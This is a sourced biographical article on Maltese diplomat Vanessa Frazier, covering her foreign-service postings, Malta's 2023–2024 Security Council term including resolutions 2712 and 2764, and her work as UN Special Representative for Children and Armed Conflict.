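# Vanessa Frazier: Maltese diplomat, UN ambassador and Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict

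## From Malta's foreign service to the United Nations, 1992 to 2022

Vanessa Frazier is a Maltese career diplomat who has served since October 2025 as the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict. From January 2020 until 2025 she was Malta's Permanent Representative to the UN in New York, where she led its delegation on the Security Council in 2023 and 2024. Before that she was ambassador in Brussels and then in Rome, and for about six years she ran the defence directorate in the office of Malta's prime minister. She joined the foreign service in 1992 and worked for the Maltese state for more than three decades, so she made most of her public statements in that period on its behalf.

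### Ambassadors and the Security Council

A Permanent Representative is a country's ambassador to the United Nations, and speaks and votes there on the government's instructions. Frazier told The Malta Independent in February 2023 that specialists in the Maltese mission each followed a subject and worked on the texts. She met them regularly, sometimes daily, and had to know how far Malta could go within what she called "our principles and our red lines". Maltese law, for example, prevented the mission from accepting certain wording on sexual and reproductive rights, a stance Frazier said was "not a personal position". When such wording appeared in a text on health funding for poor countries, which Malta did not want to block, the diplomats looked for a way around it. She also cited a yearly resolution against the glorification of Nazism. Malta and the rest of the EU voted against it because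 Russia had put in wording they could not support, so the title and the vote alone would give a false impression of Malta's view.

The Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution by voting against it. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. These elected members can propose texts, negotiate, vote and chair the Council's committees. A resolution needs nine votes, so no elected member can block one alone, though seven together could.

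Frazier told The Malta Independent that whatever the Council decides immediately becomes law for every country. That is true of its binding decisions, but the Council also issues statements and appeals that oblige nobody. In MaltaToday's *Lioness in the halls of global power*, an interview from the same month, she said elected members carry a burden that the permanent five do not, because they answer to the wider membership that voted them in.

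The presidency of the Council passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order. According to *Malta takes over Security Council presidency* (2023), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the president sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and oversees any crisis. *Passing on the Baton* (2023), from the IIEA, an Irish foreign affairs institute, explains that much of the programme comes from a UN Secretariat list of mandates due for renewal and reports due for discussion, to which the president adds a few events of its own. Members also bargain over the form of meetings. Frazier told MaltaToday that they disagree about whether a meeting should be open, what format it should take and who should speak, and that some governments see an open meeting as a provocation. The presidency lets a small country choose some of the Council's subjects for a month but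 gives it no extra vote.

### Education and first postings

Frazier, who competed for Malta in judo, traces her career to sport. She told UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, that speaking about her country abroad gave her a passion for international affairs. Her grandmother had always wanted her to become a diplomat. In 1987 Frazier left for Luther College in Iowa on a scholarship. She told MaltaToday that it felt "like I was going to the end of the world". Her mother and grandmother had not gone to university, and both pushed her to go.

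Frazier graduated in 1990 with degrees in French and business management, according to Luther College, and entered the Maltese foreign service in 1992 as a student diplomat. While in the service, she studied at the University of Malta from 1993 to 1995 for a master's degree in diplomatic studies, with a major in international law. The ministry confirmed her as First Secretary, a middle diplomatic rank, in 1994. She then worked in Valletta, first as the desk officer following relations with the United States and the Americas and later in the ministry's Mediterranean Department.

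She was later posted to Washington, Rome, London and Brussels. The fullest account of these postings is in a newsletter of the International Maritime Law Institute, where she gave a lecture in February 2021 (IMLI, 2021). The newsletter doesn't describe her duties in Washington. In London, she headed the political unit of the Malta High Commission (the name Commonwealth countries give their embassies to one another). She handled all of Malta's dealings with the British government, as well as its relations with the Commonwealth and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's London-based shipping agency. For the two years before Malta hosted the 2005 summit of Commonwealth heads of government, she represented the summit's organising taskforce in London.

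### Defence and the war in Libya

Frazier next became director of defence matters in the Office of the Prime Minister, where she advised the prime minister on running the Armed Forces of Malta and exercised civilian oversight of them. According to IMLI, she was also responsible for European defence policy, Mediterranean security and Malta's part in crisis operations overseas. *Vanessa Frazier, Special Representative of the Secretary-General for Children and Armed Conflict*, the biography published by her present office at the United Nations, dates this work to 2006 to 2011 and lists her as National Security Advisor during the same period.

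Some press reports give her a different title. MaltaToday's *Ukraine on Security Council agenda as Malta chairs debate* describes her as the prime minister's "defence attaché" until 2013. But an attaché normally works in an embassy abroad, and the same newspaper called her director of defence matters during the Libyan war of 2011, when she held the job. The title "director" and an end date of 2011 are better supported.

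That earlier report, MaltaToday's *OPM email blunder reveals MSF evacuation charter to Misurata*, describes an email from Frazier that reached the newspaper by mistake. She had written to a senior officer of the armed forces, the head of civil protection and the prime minister's chief of staff about a catamaran that Médecins Sans Frontières had chartered to carry aid from Malta to the besieged city of Misurata. Malta had alerted the coalition forces so that they could protect the ship. On the return leg the catamaran took evacuees, many of them injured, to Zarzis in Tunisia.

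IMLI credits her directorate with creating Malta's "Humanitarian Hub" for the Libyan crisis, and reports praise from several world leaders without naming them. More concretely, the French government made her a knight of its National Order of Merit for her work during the Libyan revolution.

### Brussels, Valletta and Rome

The official record of Frazier's career after the defence job is hard to follow. The United Nations notice of her latest appointment, *Secretary-General Appoints Vanessa Frazier of Malta Special Representative of Secretary-General for Children*, lists four posts with overlapping dates. A profile from the United Nations Association of New York (UNA-NYC) splits one of those posts in two, while IMLI gives an order of events but only one date.

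| Post | United Nations | UNA-NYC | IMLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambassador for Migration | 2012–2016 | 2012–2016 | First of the posts, no dates |
| Acting Permanent Secretary, foreign ministry | 2012–2013 | 2012–2013 | After the migration appointment |
| Ambassador in Brussels | 2012–2013 | NATO from 2011, Belgium and Luxembourg from 2012, all to 2013 | Before Italy |
| Ambassador to Italy | 2013–2019 | 2013–2019 | From October 2013 |

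The date of Frazier's move from Brussels to Rome is well supported. She was ambassador to Belgium, Luxembourg and NATO until October 2013, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Malta Presents Credentials*, and IMLI dates her appointment to Italy to the same month. UNA-NYC gives 2011 as the start of her NATO post, which would also be right after her defence job ended.

How she combined the other posts is less clear. An Acting Permanent Secretary stands in as the ministry's top civil servant and works in the capital, yet the notices date that post to the same two years as the embassy in Brussels. They give only years, so she may have held the two in turn or together. The migration post, if it did run to 2016, continued well into her time in Rome. She could have held both, since an ambassador for a subject need not live in any particular country, and IMLI's sequence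 does not rule it out. Her present office's biography gives dates for the acting secretaryship but omits them for the migration post.

Malta is not a member of NATO, so in Brussels she headed a partner country's mission to the alliance. In Rome she was also ambassador to San Marino and represented Malta at the three UN food agencies based in the city: the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Her six years in Rome were her longest embassy posting but are among the least documented of her career. The biographies list honours from that period, including a lifetime achievement award from Malta's foreign ministry in 2019, but no particular negotiation or agreement.

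### Arrival in New York

Frazier presented her credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres on 6 January 2020. She told UN Today that her government had sent her specifically to prepare for and lead a term on the Security Council. Malta had entered the race for a seat in 2011, under Prime Minister Lawrence Gonzi, and no rival had come forward by 2021, according to Lovin Malta's *This Maltese Woman Is Making History At The UN*.

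University of Malta (2021), reporting an announcement by the foreign ministry, calls her the first woman to hold the post, as do Luther College and MaltaToday. The UN's biographies of her do not include the claim, but none of the published accounts contradicts it.

Frazier served as a vice-president of the 74th General Assembly as Malta's representative, since the office is held by countries. Malta was elected by acclamation on 4 June 2019, together with fourteen other states, according to the United Nations' *Delegates Elect Permanent Representative of Nigeria President of Seventy-Fourth General Assembly*. Frazier was still ambassador in Rome and took over Malta's place mid-session, when she became its representative to the United Nations.

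### The Second Committee

Chairing the Second Committee was the most senior personal office Frazier held at the UN before the Security Council term. Every member state sits on each of the General Assembly's six main committees, and the Second deals with economic and financial questions. Missions Malta's *Malta elected as Rapporteur of the UN General Assembly Second Committee* (2022) lists poverty, financing for development, climate change, globalisation and food security among its subjects. Delegates negotiate draft resolutions from October, approve them by consensus or by vote, and send them to the full Assembly, which votes again. The resolutions are recommendations and do not bind governments as a Security Council decision can, but the Assembly uses them to convene conferences, request reports and settle wording that diplomats reuse in later texts.

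Frazier first needed the nomination of her regional group, Western European and Other States. No other group put up a rival, and on 7 June 2021 the delegates elected her by acclamation to chair the committee for the session opening that autumn. The United Nations' *Electing Maldives Foreign Minister Abdulla Shahid President of Seventy-Sixth Session* lists the other four officers in the bureau that runs the committee: Nadja Micael of Eritrea, Karolina Krywulak of Poland and Claudia Larue of the Dominican Republic as vice-chairs, and Prathma Uprety of Nepal as rapporteur.

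All five were women. Frazier and the outgoing chair, from Nepal, had asked each regional group to put forward a qualified woman if it had one. "I couldn't force them," she told Lovin Malta, "but I asked them to try and make it happen." She argued that younger diplomats can more easily picture themselves in a post once they have seen someone like them in it. She told The Malta Independent that each intake of diplomats is evenly split between men and women, but that family life and constant moves between postings drive more of the women out. Fewer than 50 of the 193 Permanent Representatives were women at the time.

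The notice of her 2025 appointment calls this the first and only all-women bureau in UN history. In 2021, in the United Nations' *Closing Remarks at Second Committee*, Assistant Secretary-General Maria-Francesca Spatolisano congratulated it as the first all-women bureau of that committee, and IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, described it the same way. This narrower claim is well supported, but the notice does not offer the comparison with every other bureau since 1945 that the broader claim would require.

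The session ran from 1 October to 23 November 2021 under pandemic restrictions, and negotiations covered only a limited number of paragraphs in each draft. The Assembly later adopted 37 resolutions and two decisions from the session, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 37 Resolutions*. In one resolution, it expressed "profound alarm" that greenhouse gas emissions were still rising and urged governments to align their recovery from COVID-19 with international agreements. The Assembly also called for a fourth international conference on small island developing states, in 2024.

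Several of the 37 texts divided the membership, so it is generous of the foreign ministry to credit Frazier, on its Missions Malta site, with leading all 193 member states to adopt them. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2022) shows that at the closing meeting, with Frazier in the chair, the committee approved a resolution against unilateral economic sanctions by 119 votes to 6, with 47 abstentions, including Malta's. Minutes later the committee voted to keep a disputed paragraph in a resolution on illicit financial flows, and Malta voted against keeping it. A chair does not represent her country while running the meeting. If Frazier had stepped down, one of the vice-chairs would have replaced her, rather than another Maltese diplomat.

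In May 2022 she also became president of that year's meeting of the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty that grew out of a 1967 proposal by Malta's ambassador Arvid Pardo. The following month, the General Assembly elected Malta to the Security Council, alongside Ecuador, Japan, Mozambique and Switzerland. Frazier expanded the mission from four people to forty for the two-year term. She organised them by subject, without a separate Council team, because she wanted all of them to share in the work.

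## Malta's Security Council term, 2023 and 2024

Malta won its Council seat on 9 June 2022 with 185 votes in the General Assembly. Kubiak Greer's *Noon Briefing Highlights* (2022) reports that 192 states voted and that each candidate needed two-thirds of them, or 128. Security Council Report, an independent institute that follows the Council, lists Malta and Switzerland in *Security Council Elections 2022* (2022) as the only candidates for the two seats open to their regional group. The Assembly has to hold a formal ballot even when candidates are unopposed. Malta had served on the Council once before, in 1983 and 1984.

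When the term began in January 2023, Frazier raised the Maltese flag outside the Council chamber. According to MaltaToday's *Malta takes seat on UN security council*, she named four priorities for Malta: children in armed conflict, the role of women in peace and security, climate change, and literacy as a tool for building peace. The foreign minister, Ian Borg, gave the same four in MaltaToday's *Children in conflict, sea level rise, EU and Ukraine in Malta programme*, so they were government policy rather than her personal programme. Children in armed conflict became the subject of Malta's two main resolutions and of an event in each of its presidencies, but Malta held no separate event on literacy in either.

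### February 2023: sea levels and Ukraine

Malta took the Council presidency in the second month of its term. Borg was to chair the biggest meetings, including debates on sea levels and Ukraine and a session on cooperation with the European Union. Frazier presented the month's programme and took questions. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for February*, she said that the debate on sea levels would only give the subject an "elevated platform". When a reporter recalled that Ireland had proposed a resolution on climate and security during its own term and that it had been vetoed, Frazier said Malta did not intend to propose another.

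The debate on 14 February was the Council's first open debate on rising seas, and it drew more than 70 speakers. In the United Nations' *Climate Change-induced Sea-Level Rise Direct Threat to Millions around World*, Guterres warned that whole populations could be forced to move and would compete for fresh water and land. Romania's foreign minister, Bogdan Aurescu, explained that states measure their maritime zones from baselines on the coast, so they could lose fishing grounds and seabed resources if the coast retreats. A low-lying country could lose all its territory. Aurescu wanted governments to treat the existing baselines as fixed. The United States said it would not challenge maritime zones that states had left unchanged as the sea rose.

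Brazil, then an elected member, replied that climate change lay outside the Council's mandate and that the Council had no tools to fight it. India and Russia also doubted the scientific link between climate and conflict. Indonesia said the Council should deal with the security effects of climate change but leave climate change itself to the UN's climate treaty. Given these disagreements, a resolution would have been unlikely to pass, and the Council adopted nothing. Malta did give small island states a chance to address the Council, and some asked for a UN special representative on climate and security.

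The Council met on Ukraine five times that month. On 8 February, the former Pink Floyd musician Roger Waters briefed it at Russia's invitation. Ukraine's representative called him another "brick in the wall" of Russian propaganda, according to the United Nations account, and the American delegate questioned his qualifications to brief the Council on arms control or European security. On 24 February, the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion, ministers held a debate. Frazier had told reporters to expect no resolution or other outcome.

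Four days after the anniversary debate, Russia's Permanent Representative, Vassily Nebenzia, formally complained about Malta's presidency in a letter accusing Malta of deciding matters unilaterally and openly taking sides (Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN, *Carta de fecha 28 de febrero de 2023*, 2023, Spanish version). He objected that Malta had let Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, speak before the Council's members, when ministers from Africa and Latin America did not have that privilege. He considered calling for a minute's silence the president's prerogative, but a visiting delegation had done so and the president had supported it. He also wrote that Malta had invited too many EU governments, all of which repeated the same arguments.

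Another charge concerned Malta's choice of speakers on Syria. On 7 February Malta had added the head of the chemical weapons watchdog's investigation team to the speakers. Russia and some other members reject the team's legitimacy. The team had just published findings on who carried out a chemical attack in Douma in 2018, and Frazier had described the report to the press as a "very important development".

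Russia was a party to the war under discussion, and it objected to the EU speakers largely because of their views. The complaint about the speaking order is stronger, because control of the speakers' list is one of the few real powers a president has. The charge about the minute's silence concerns Borg more than Frazier, because he was the announced chair of the anniversary meeting.

The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review February 2023* (2023) lists only one resolution, which extended sanctions on Yemen, and one presidential statement, which required the agreement of all fifteen members. The statement, of 20 February, expressed "deep concern and dismay" at Israel's announcement of more settlement building. It was the Council's first presidential statement on the Israeli-Palestinian question since 2014.

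### Resolution 2712 and the war in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its war in Gaza, the Council rejected four draft resolutions in ten days. The United States vetoed one of them, and Russia and China vetoed another. Members disagreed over whether to ask for a ceasefire or only for pauses in the fighting, and over what to say about Hamas and about Israel's right to defend itself.

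Malta, which chaired the Council's working group on children in armed conflict, drafted a narrower text focused on children. Its diplomats consulted Council members, countries in the region and humanitarian organisations, according to *UN Security Council adopts Malta’s resolution* (2023), by Malta's Permanent Mission to the UN. The account credits the mission as a whole rather than Frazier individually. An earlier draft demanded humanitarian pauses and the release of the hostages, but the wording was softened during the talks to call for both.

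On 15 November the Council adopted the text as resolution 2712, by 12 votes to none with three abstentions. It calls for "urgent and extended" humanitarian pauses and corridors throughout Gaza, long enough for aid to get in, for rescuers to look for children under damaged buildings, and for sick or injured children to leave for treatment. A humanitarian pause stops the fighting for a limited time and purpose, after which both sides are free to resume it. The resolution also calls for the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages held by Hamas and other groups.

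The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia abstained. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that the resolution did not condemn Hamas for the October attack, and the United States also objected that it did not mention Israel's right of self-defence. Russia objected that it did not call for a ceasefire. Before the vote, Russia had proposed an amendment calling for a truce leading to an end of hostilities, but it failed. Malta avoided a veto by leaving out both the condemnation and the call for a ceasefire, though no permanent member championed the text.

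Israel rejected the resolution. Nine days later, on 24 November, a pause began under a deal between Israel and Hamas brokered by Qatar, Egypt and the United States. Hamas and other groups freed more than a hundred hostages, Israel released 240 Palestinian prisoners, and more aid entered Gaza before fighting resumed on 1 December. The resolution may have added some pressure, but the terms came from separate negotiations in which Malta had no part.

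Malta's mission had called the vote "an important first step", but it had little lasting effect in Gaza. In April 2024 the UN's aid coordinator for Gaza was still reporting to the Council on efforts to set up a system for getting supplies in, and members were still condemning bureaucratic obstacles to deliveries. In December, at the UN Security Council's *9823rd meeting* (2024), Algeria quoted the head of UNICEF as saying that more than 14,500 children had reportedly died in Gaza in fourteen months.

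### April 2024: Iran's attack and Palestinian membership

Malta's second presidency was busier. The Council held 30 formal meetings in April 2024, according to the official assessment that Frazier (2024) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 27 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Malta*. The Maltese mission wrote the assessment after consulting the other members, but it is not a consensus document. Borg again chaired some of the larger events, including a debate on young people in the Mediterranean and the quarterly debate on the Middle East. Deputy Prime Minister Christopher Fearne chaired a debate on sexual violence in war. Frazier presided over the emergency meeting on Iran and the vote on Palestinian membership.

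On 1 April an Israeli strike hit Iran's diplomatic premises in Damascus. The next day, at an emergency meeting that Russia had requested, Malta's representative urged every side to hold back. "Cool heads must prevail, or the consequences will be catastrophic," she said, according to the United Nations report. On 13 April Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel. The same day, Israel wrote to the president of the Council to request a meeting and asked the Council to "unequivocally condemn" Iran, as Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Iranian Airborne Attack against Israel* (2024) describes.

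Frazier convened the meeting for the following afternoon, a Sunday. After Guterres briefed the members, she gave Malta's position. A president who does this announces that she is speaking in her national capacity, so that nobody takes her words for the Council's. Frazier warned that the region could spiral out of control unless all sides stepped back, and called the earlier Israeli strike in Damascus "deplorable" (Frazier, 2024, *Security Council briefing on the situation in the Middle East*).

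Others disagreed about whether to start with Iran's attack or the earlier Damascus strike. The British representative said that Iran was "intent on sowing chaos in the region", while Russia's asked why Guterres had condemned Iran at once but had not offered to brief the Council after the Damascus strike, according to United Nations coverage. Israel got its meeting within a day, but the Council adopted no text and did not issue the condemnation Israel sought. The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review April 2024* (2024) lists five press statements for the month, on subjects from Colombia to attacks on aid workers in Gaza, and none on Iran's attack.

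As Council president, Frazier received a letter dated 2 April asking the Council to reconsider the Palestinian application for UN membership, first made in 2011. The General Assembly can admit a new member only if the Council recommends it. On 8 April, Frazier referred the application to the Council's committee on admissions, which met twice and reported on 16 April that it could not agree. Algeria then put forward a draft resolution recommending admission.

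Frazier presided over the vote on 18 April. The UN Security Council's *9609th meeting* (2024) records 12 votes in favour, including Malta's; one against, by the United States; and two abstentions, by Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Frazier announced that the draft had failed because a permanent member had voted against it. Before the vote, Algeria's representative had thanked her for her "hard work and personal commitment" that month, but her role that evening was procedural.

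The American delegate, Robert Wood, said his country supported a Palestinian state, but that only direct negotiations with Israel could bring one about. He also questioned whether Palestine met the legal criteria for a state, since Hamas held power in Gaza. Slovenia answered that membership would complement negotiations, not replace them. Guyana counted at least 792 formal Council meetings on the Palestinian question since 1947 and argued that the Council had spent them treating symptoms.

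Malta's vote for Palestinian membership was consistent with its earlier policy. Malta had supported a General Assembly request for the International Court of Justice's opinion on the Israeli occupation, while Germany and Italy voted against it. Discussing that request in 2023, Frazier told The Malta Independent that EU governments "don't see eye-to-eye on Palestine anymore". On membership, however, all three EU states then on the Council (France, Malta and Slovenia) voted in favour.

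A second veto followed on 24 April, when Russia blocked a draft by Japan and the United States on weapons of mass destruction in outer space. Malta voted for the draft and against an amendment that Russia and China had proposed. The Council's only resolution of the month extended the peacekeeping mission in South Sudan.

### Criticism of Malta's Gaza diplomacy

Some of the criticism of Malta came from other Council members. The United States and the United Kingdom thought resolution 2712 too soft on Hamas, and Russia thought it too weak without a ceasefire. The most direct criticism of Frazier appeared later, in *Guterres names Maltese envoy to UN post with power to blacklist Jerusalem*, Wagenheim's report for the Jewish news service JNS on her 2025 appointment. Wagenheim describes her as the de facto leader of the ten elected members on the Gaza war. He acknowledges that she spoke up for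 the hostages several times, but writes that she more often insisted on a ceasefire and unimpeded aid without tying either directly to their release.

Resolution 2712 calls for humanitarian pauses and for the hostages' unconditional release, without making one depend on the other. The same is true of resolution 2728, the elected members' demand for a ceasefire in March 2024. The dispute was about whether aid and a ceasefire should wait for a release. A link would have given Hamas a stronger reason to free the hostages, but it would also have made food and medicine for children depend on what Hamas did.

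Wagenheim also reports that Frazier called UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, a "stabilizing force in Gaza and in the region". Israel and the United States have accused the agency of ties to Palestinian terrorism, and Israel has presented evidence that some of its staff took part in the October attack. Frazier's view was close to the common one in the Council, according to the assessment of the April presidency that she submitted. Members described the agency's role as indispensable and stabilising, and commended the speed of the investigations into its staff. Malta's own mission wrote the assessment, and it does not settle the charges against the agency.

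Frazier answered questions about Israel's conduct at the start of April 2024, after the raid on al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. "The right to protect your country comes with responsibility," she told reporters, according to MaltaToday's *Vanessa Frazier on Israel hospital raid*. She said that retaliation had to stay within international law and that Malta had always deplored attacks on humanitarian sites. In these remarks she accepted that Israel may defend itself but did not say how much force the law allows, which was the main point of disagreement between Israel and its critics.

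Wagenheim notes that Frazier often spoke for the elected members or for the whole Council. In those statements, she presented positions that Malta and other governments had agreed on.

### The working group and the sanctions committee

Elected Council members exert much of their influence through the committees they chair. In both years Frazier chaired the Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict, in which all fifteen Council members examine the UN's reports on how armies and armed groups treat children in particular countries. The group then agrees on conclusions addressed to governments, armed groups and UN bodies. It works by consensus, so a single member can hold up the conclusions.

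With Malta as chair and Ecuador as vice-chair, the group agreed on nine sets of conclusions, covering Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Colombia, Iraq, Mali, Nigeria, the Philippines, Somalia and South Sudan. The conclusions recommend steps for others to take, and Ecuador's delegate called them "road maps".

Malta used its Council presidencies to bring the subject of children and armed conflict before the full Council. In February 2023 it held a briefing on preventing violations against children. The United Nations' *Non-paper providing a summary of proposals* (2023), an informal paper, then set out ideas for implementing an existing resolution on prevention. In April 2024 Malta held a briefing on the denial of humanitarian access to children. Virginia Gamba, then the Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, told members that such denial was among the most common violations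 the UN had verified. She wanted the Council to make blocking aid a ground for sanctions.

Frazier also chaired the committee that oversees sanctions on ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida. The committee keeps a list of people and groups linked to the two organisations, and every country must freeze their assets, bar them from travel and deny them weapons. Its members decide by consensus whom to add or remove, and the chair runs the process and looks for agreement.

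Frazier served as facilitator for the Iran nuclear agreement, a task that Malta took over from Ireland, and reported to the Council on how governments were carrying out resolution 2231. In that resolution, the Council had endorsed the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The facilitator helps Council members with questions about the resolution but doesn't negotiate the deal. By 2023 the deal was already in trouble, because the United States had left it five years earlier and Iran had since gone far beyond its limits. Frazier was still addressing the Council on the issue on 17 December 2024, two weeks before Malta's term ended.

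The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Vanessa Frazier of Malta Special Representative* credits her with advancing "human rights, child protection, and humanitarian language" in her sanctions and Iran roles. It gives no example of a text she changed, so her effect in those roles is harder to judge than in the working group, whose nine conclusions are on record.

### Resolution 2764 and the end of UN missions

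In the last days of its term, Malta returned to the subject of children with the less divisive question of who protects them when a UN peace operation leaves a country. Missions often employ child protection advisers, who record abuses, train peacekeepers and press armies and armed groups to release children. These posts end when the mission closes. The UN's ordinary development and humanitarian agencies remain, but they may not have the staff or money to take over. At the December 2024 meeting, Guyana said abrupt closures had already done harm, and the United Kingdom pointed to the changes then under way in Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

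The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2764 (2024)* directs the Secretary-General to have officials assess how many child protection advisers a mission needs, and what they should do, whenever the UN prepares, renews or winds down an operation. Each mission should recruit and train its advisers quickly and include them when it plans its departure. Before the mission leaves, its head should coordinate with the Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, the country's government and the officials who monitor abuses, and hand the core child protection tasks to the UN agencies that stay.

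The text also encourages governments and financial institutions to strengthen national authorities and local groups, particularly those that help children released by armed forces return to their communities. Regional bodies such as the African Union should identify early which partners can take over part of the work.

Frazier introduced the draft on 20 December 2024, and the Council adopted it by 15 votes to none. It had 111 co-sponsors, more than half the UN's membership, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2764* (2024). Russia, which had accused Malta's presidency of bias in 2023, thanked Frazier by name and credited her team's "constructive approach" for the Council's unity. Russia also welcomed the request that information on violations be accurate, objective, reliable and verifiable.

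The resolution won broad support partly because it imposes few obligations. It sets no deadline and mostly calls on or encourages others to act. It creates no fund, but suggests voluntary contributions as one source of money. The work could still go undone if a mission leaves in a hurry or a host government wants the monitors gone. UN officials can cite the resolution as an agreed standard when they ask for staff and planning time, but the governments that fund the UN decide whether they get either.

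## Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, since October 2025

On 3 October 2025 Guterres appointed Frazier his Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, at the rank of Under-Secretary-General. She succeeded Virginia Gamba of Argentina, who had held the post for eight years. Najat Maalla M'jid, the Special Representative on Violence against Children, covered the job until Frazier arrived. When it announced the appointment, the United Nations cited Frazier's time as chair of the Council's working group. She now reports to the Secretary-General instead of Malta, and her duties include telling governments about abuses their own forces have committed against children.

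### How the office works

The General Assembly created the post in resolution 51/77, after a 1996 report on children in war by Graça Machel, a former education minister of Mozambique. UNICEF's head, Catherine Russell (2026), recalled in *Africa* that Machel showed fighters were deliberately targeting and recruiting children. The Security Council has treated children and armed conflict as a matter of international peace and security since 1999.

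The Special Representative works to end six "grave violations": recruitment and use of children, killing and maiming, abduction, rape and other sexual violence, attacks on schools and hospitals, and denial of humanitarian access. Each year her office compiles the verified cases into a report, which the Secretary-General issues in his name.

UN monitors gather the cases under a system that the Council requested in resolution 1612 of 2005. They have to confirm that an incident happened and, where they can, establish who was responsible. *Children and armed conflict* (2026), the UN's report for 2025, excludes from its total 4,588 reported killings of children in Gaza that UN staff had not yet verified. Staff had verified another 2,668 killings there but had attributed only 150 of them, all to Israeli forces. They were still working to establish who was responsible for the other 2,518.

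The UN counts incidents by the date it verifies them, so the 2025 total includes some that happened earlier. The total is also incomplete, because monitors cannot always reach the place or the victims. The UN lost much of its capacity to check cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and Sudan as peace operations there shrank or closed, so a lower figure from one of these countries may only mean that fewer people were checking.

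The Secretary-General lists the offenders in annexes to the report. According to Security Council Report's *Children and Armed Conflict* (2026), any of the violations except the denial of humanitarian access can put an army or armed group on the list. Guterres sometimes gives a warning first. In June 2026 he wrote that the Congolese army, two Haitian security forces and Israeli settler groups should go on the list if their violations stayed as high in 2026. He gave Israeli forces the same warning over children killed and maimed in Lebanon. A listing mainly damages a government's reputation, but in 2015 the Secretary-General at the time decided that the UN would no longer accept repeatedly listed states in its peace operations.

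To get off the list, a party normally has to agree an action plan with the UN and carry it out. The plan commits it to steps with deadlines, which can include checking recruits' ages and releasing any children in its ranks. The UN stopped listing Somalia's army and police for recruiting children after they worked through their plans and a 2019 road map. It still lists both for killing and maiming and for sexual violence, because it judges each violation separately. Myanmar's armed forces have agreed to such a plan, yet the UN lists them for all five violations. A few groups leave the list because they cease to exist, as the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham did when it dissolved itself in January 2025.

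The UN has signed more than 40 action plans. Newsroom America's *UK Urges UN to Protect 30 Years of Work on Children* (2026), which reports a British statement, credits these plans with separating more than 220,000 children from armed forces and groups. Security Council Report more plausibly credits the releases to the UN's work on children and armed conflict as a whole. The Taliban have no action plan, but they released 185 boys after contacts with the UN.

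### Visits and negotiations

Frazier's first official trip took her to Addis Ababa in November 2025, where she met officials from the Ethiopian government and the African Union. Her office monitors 14 situations in Africa. The African Union later appointed Jainaba Jagne, a Gambian ambassador, as its first special envoy for children affected by armed conflict. Frazier, who had worked with Jagne before, welcomed the choice. The two offices now share a project on early warning and prevention.

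In December Frazier met Taliban representatives in Doha. In February 2026 she went to Syria, where the new government named a contact person for her office and committed to working on a plan with the UN. It had not adopted one by June.

Frazier had two tasks in Ukraine and Russia in April 2026: her usual work on grave violations, and the return of Ukrainian children taken to Russia or to occupied territory. The General Assembly had called for the children's return in a 2025 resolution, and Guterres had assigned her office to mediate on his behalf.

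Frazier's five-day visit to Ukraine ended on 19 April. According to the UN (2026), she met Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha and the First Lady, Olena Zelenska, and visited a school in a Kharkiv metro station. Ukraine is not on the list but has had a joint prevention plan with the UN since 2023. Frazier praised the plan but also raised the recruitment of children through social media and asked Ukraine to reconsider its suspension of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

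Frazier spent two days in Russia, where she met the deputy foreign minister, defence officials, prosecutors and the presidential commissioner for children's rights. She also visited damaged sites in Belgorod, near the Ukrainian border. The UN reported that she pressed for a joint commitment plan. Afterwards she told UN News (2026) that the Russian side had been "very open" but that the two sides still had to negotiate how to agree on the commitments. Russia also arranged for her to see some of the Ukrainian children on its territory.

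By June the visit had led to access and talks but no signed plan. Guterres welcomed Ukrainian reports that more than 740 children had returned, but did not link any of the returns to Frazier's visit. He said the whereabouts of other children remained unknown.

Frazier appears to have visited Haiti between her trip to Russia and mid-June, based on the order of the UN announcements. Guterres's June report added the Haitian gangs Gran Grif, Kraze Barye and 400 Mawozo to the list. A programme run by UNICEF and the Haitian authorities had already helped 573 children return to civilian life in 2025.

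She first visited Colombia later, apparently in the autumn, judging by the UN's placement of the news above her October statement to the Security Council. In June her office was already negotiating action plans with listed parties there, but none of the three Colombian entries on the list, the ELN, the Clan del Golfo and dissident factions of the FARC, had one.

### The figures for 2024 and 2025

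In March 2026 Frazier presented her first report to the Human Rights Council. In *Statement to the Human Rights Council by Vanessa Frazier*, she gave the 2024 total as 41,370 verified violations against 22,495 children, with violations up 25 per cent from 2023. She said that the trend had not reversed in 2025 and that the UN was losing money and staff for monitoring. She also reported that Iraq, Pakistan and the Philippines no longer appeared in the Secretary-General's report. Her statement covered December 2024 to December 2025, so most of the work it described took place before she took office.

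For 2025, the UN verified 38,558 violations affecting 24,174 children. The number of children was the highest since the mandate began, although the number of violations was about 7 per cent lower than in 2024. The UN adds children and incidents together in the violations total, and 3,176 children suffered more than one violation.

| Grave violation | Verified in 2025 | What the UN counts | Can lead to listing |
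|---|---|---|---|
| Killing and maiming | 14,224 | Children (6,266 killed, 7,958 maimed) | Yes |
| Denial of humanitarian access | 8,322 | Incidents | No |
| Recruitment and use | 6,607 | Children | Yes |
| Abduction | 5,129 | Children | Yes |
| Attacks on schools and hospitals | 2,493 | Attacks | Yes |
| Rape and other sexual violence | 1,783 | Children | Yes |

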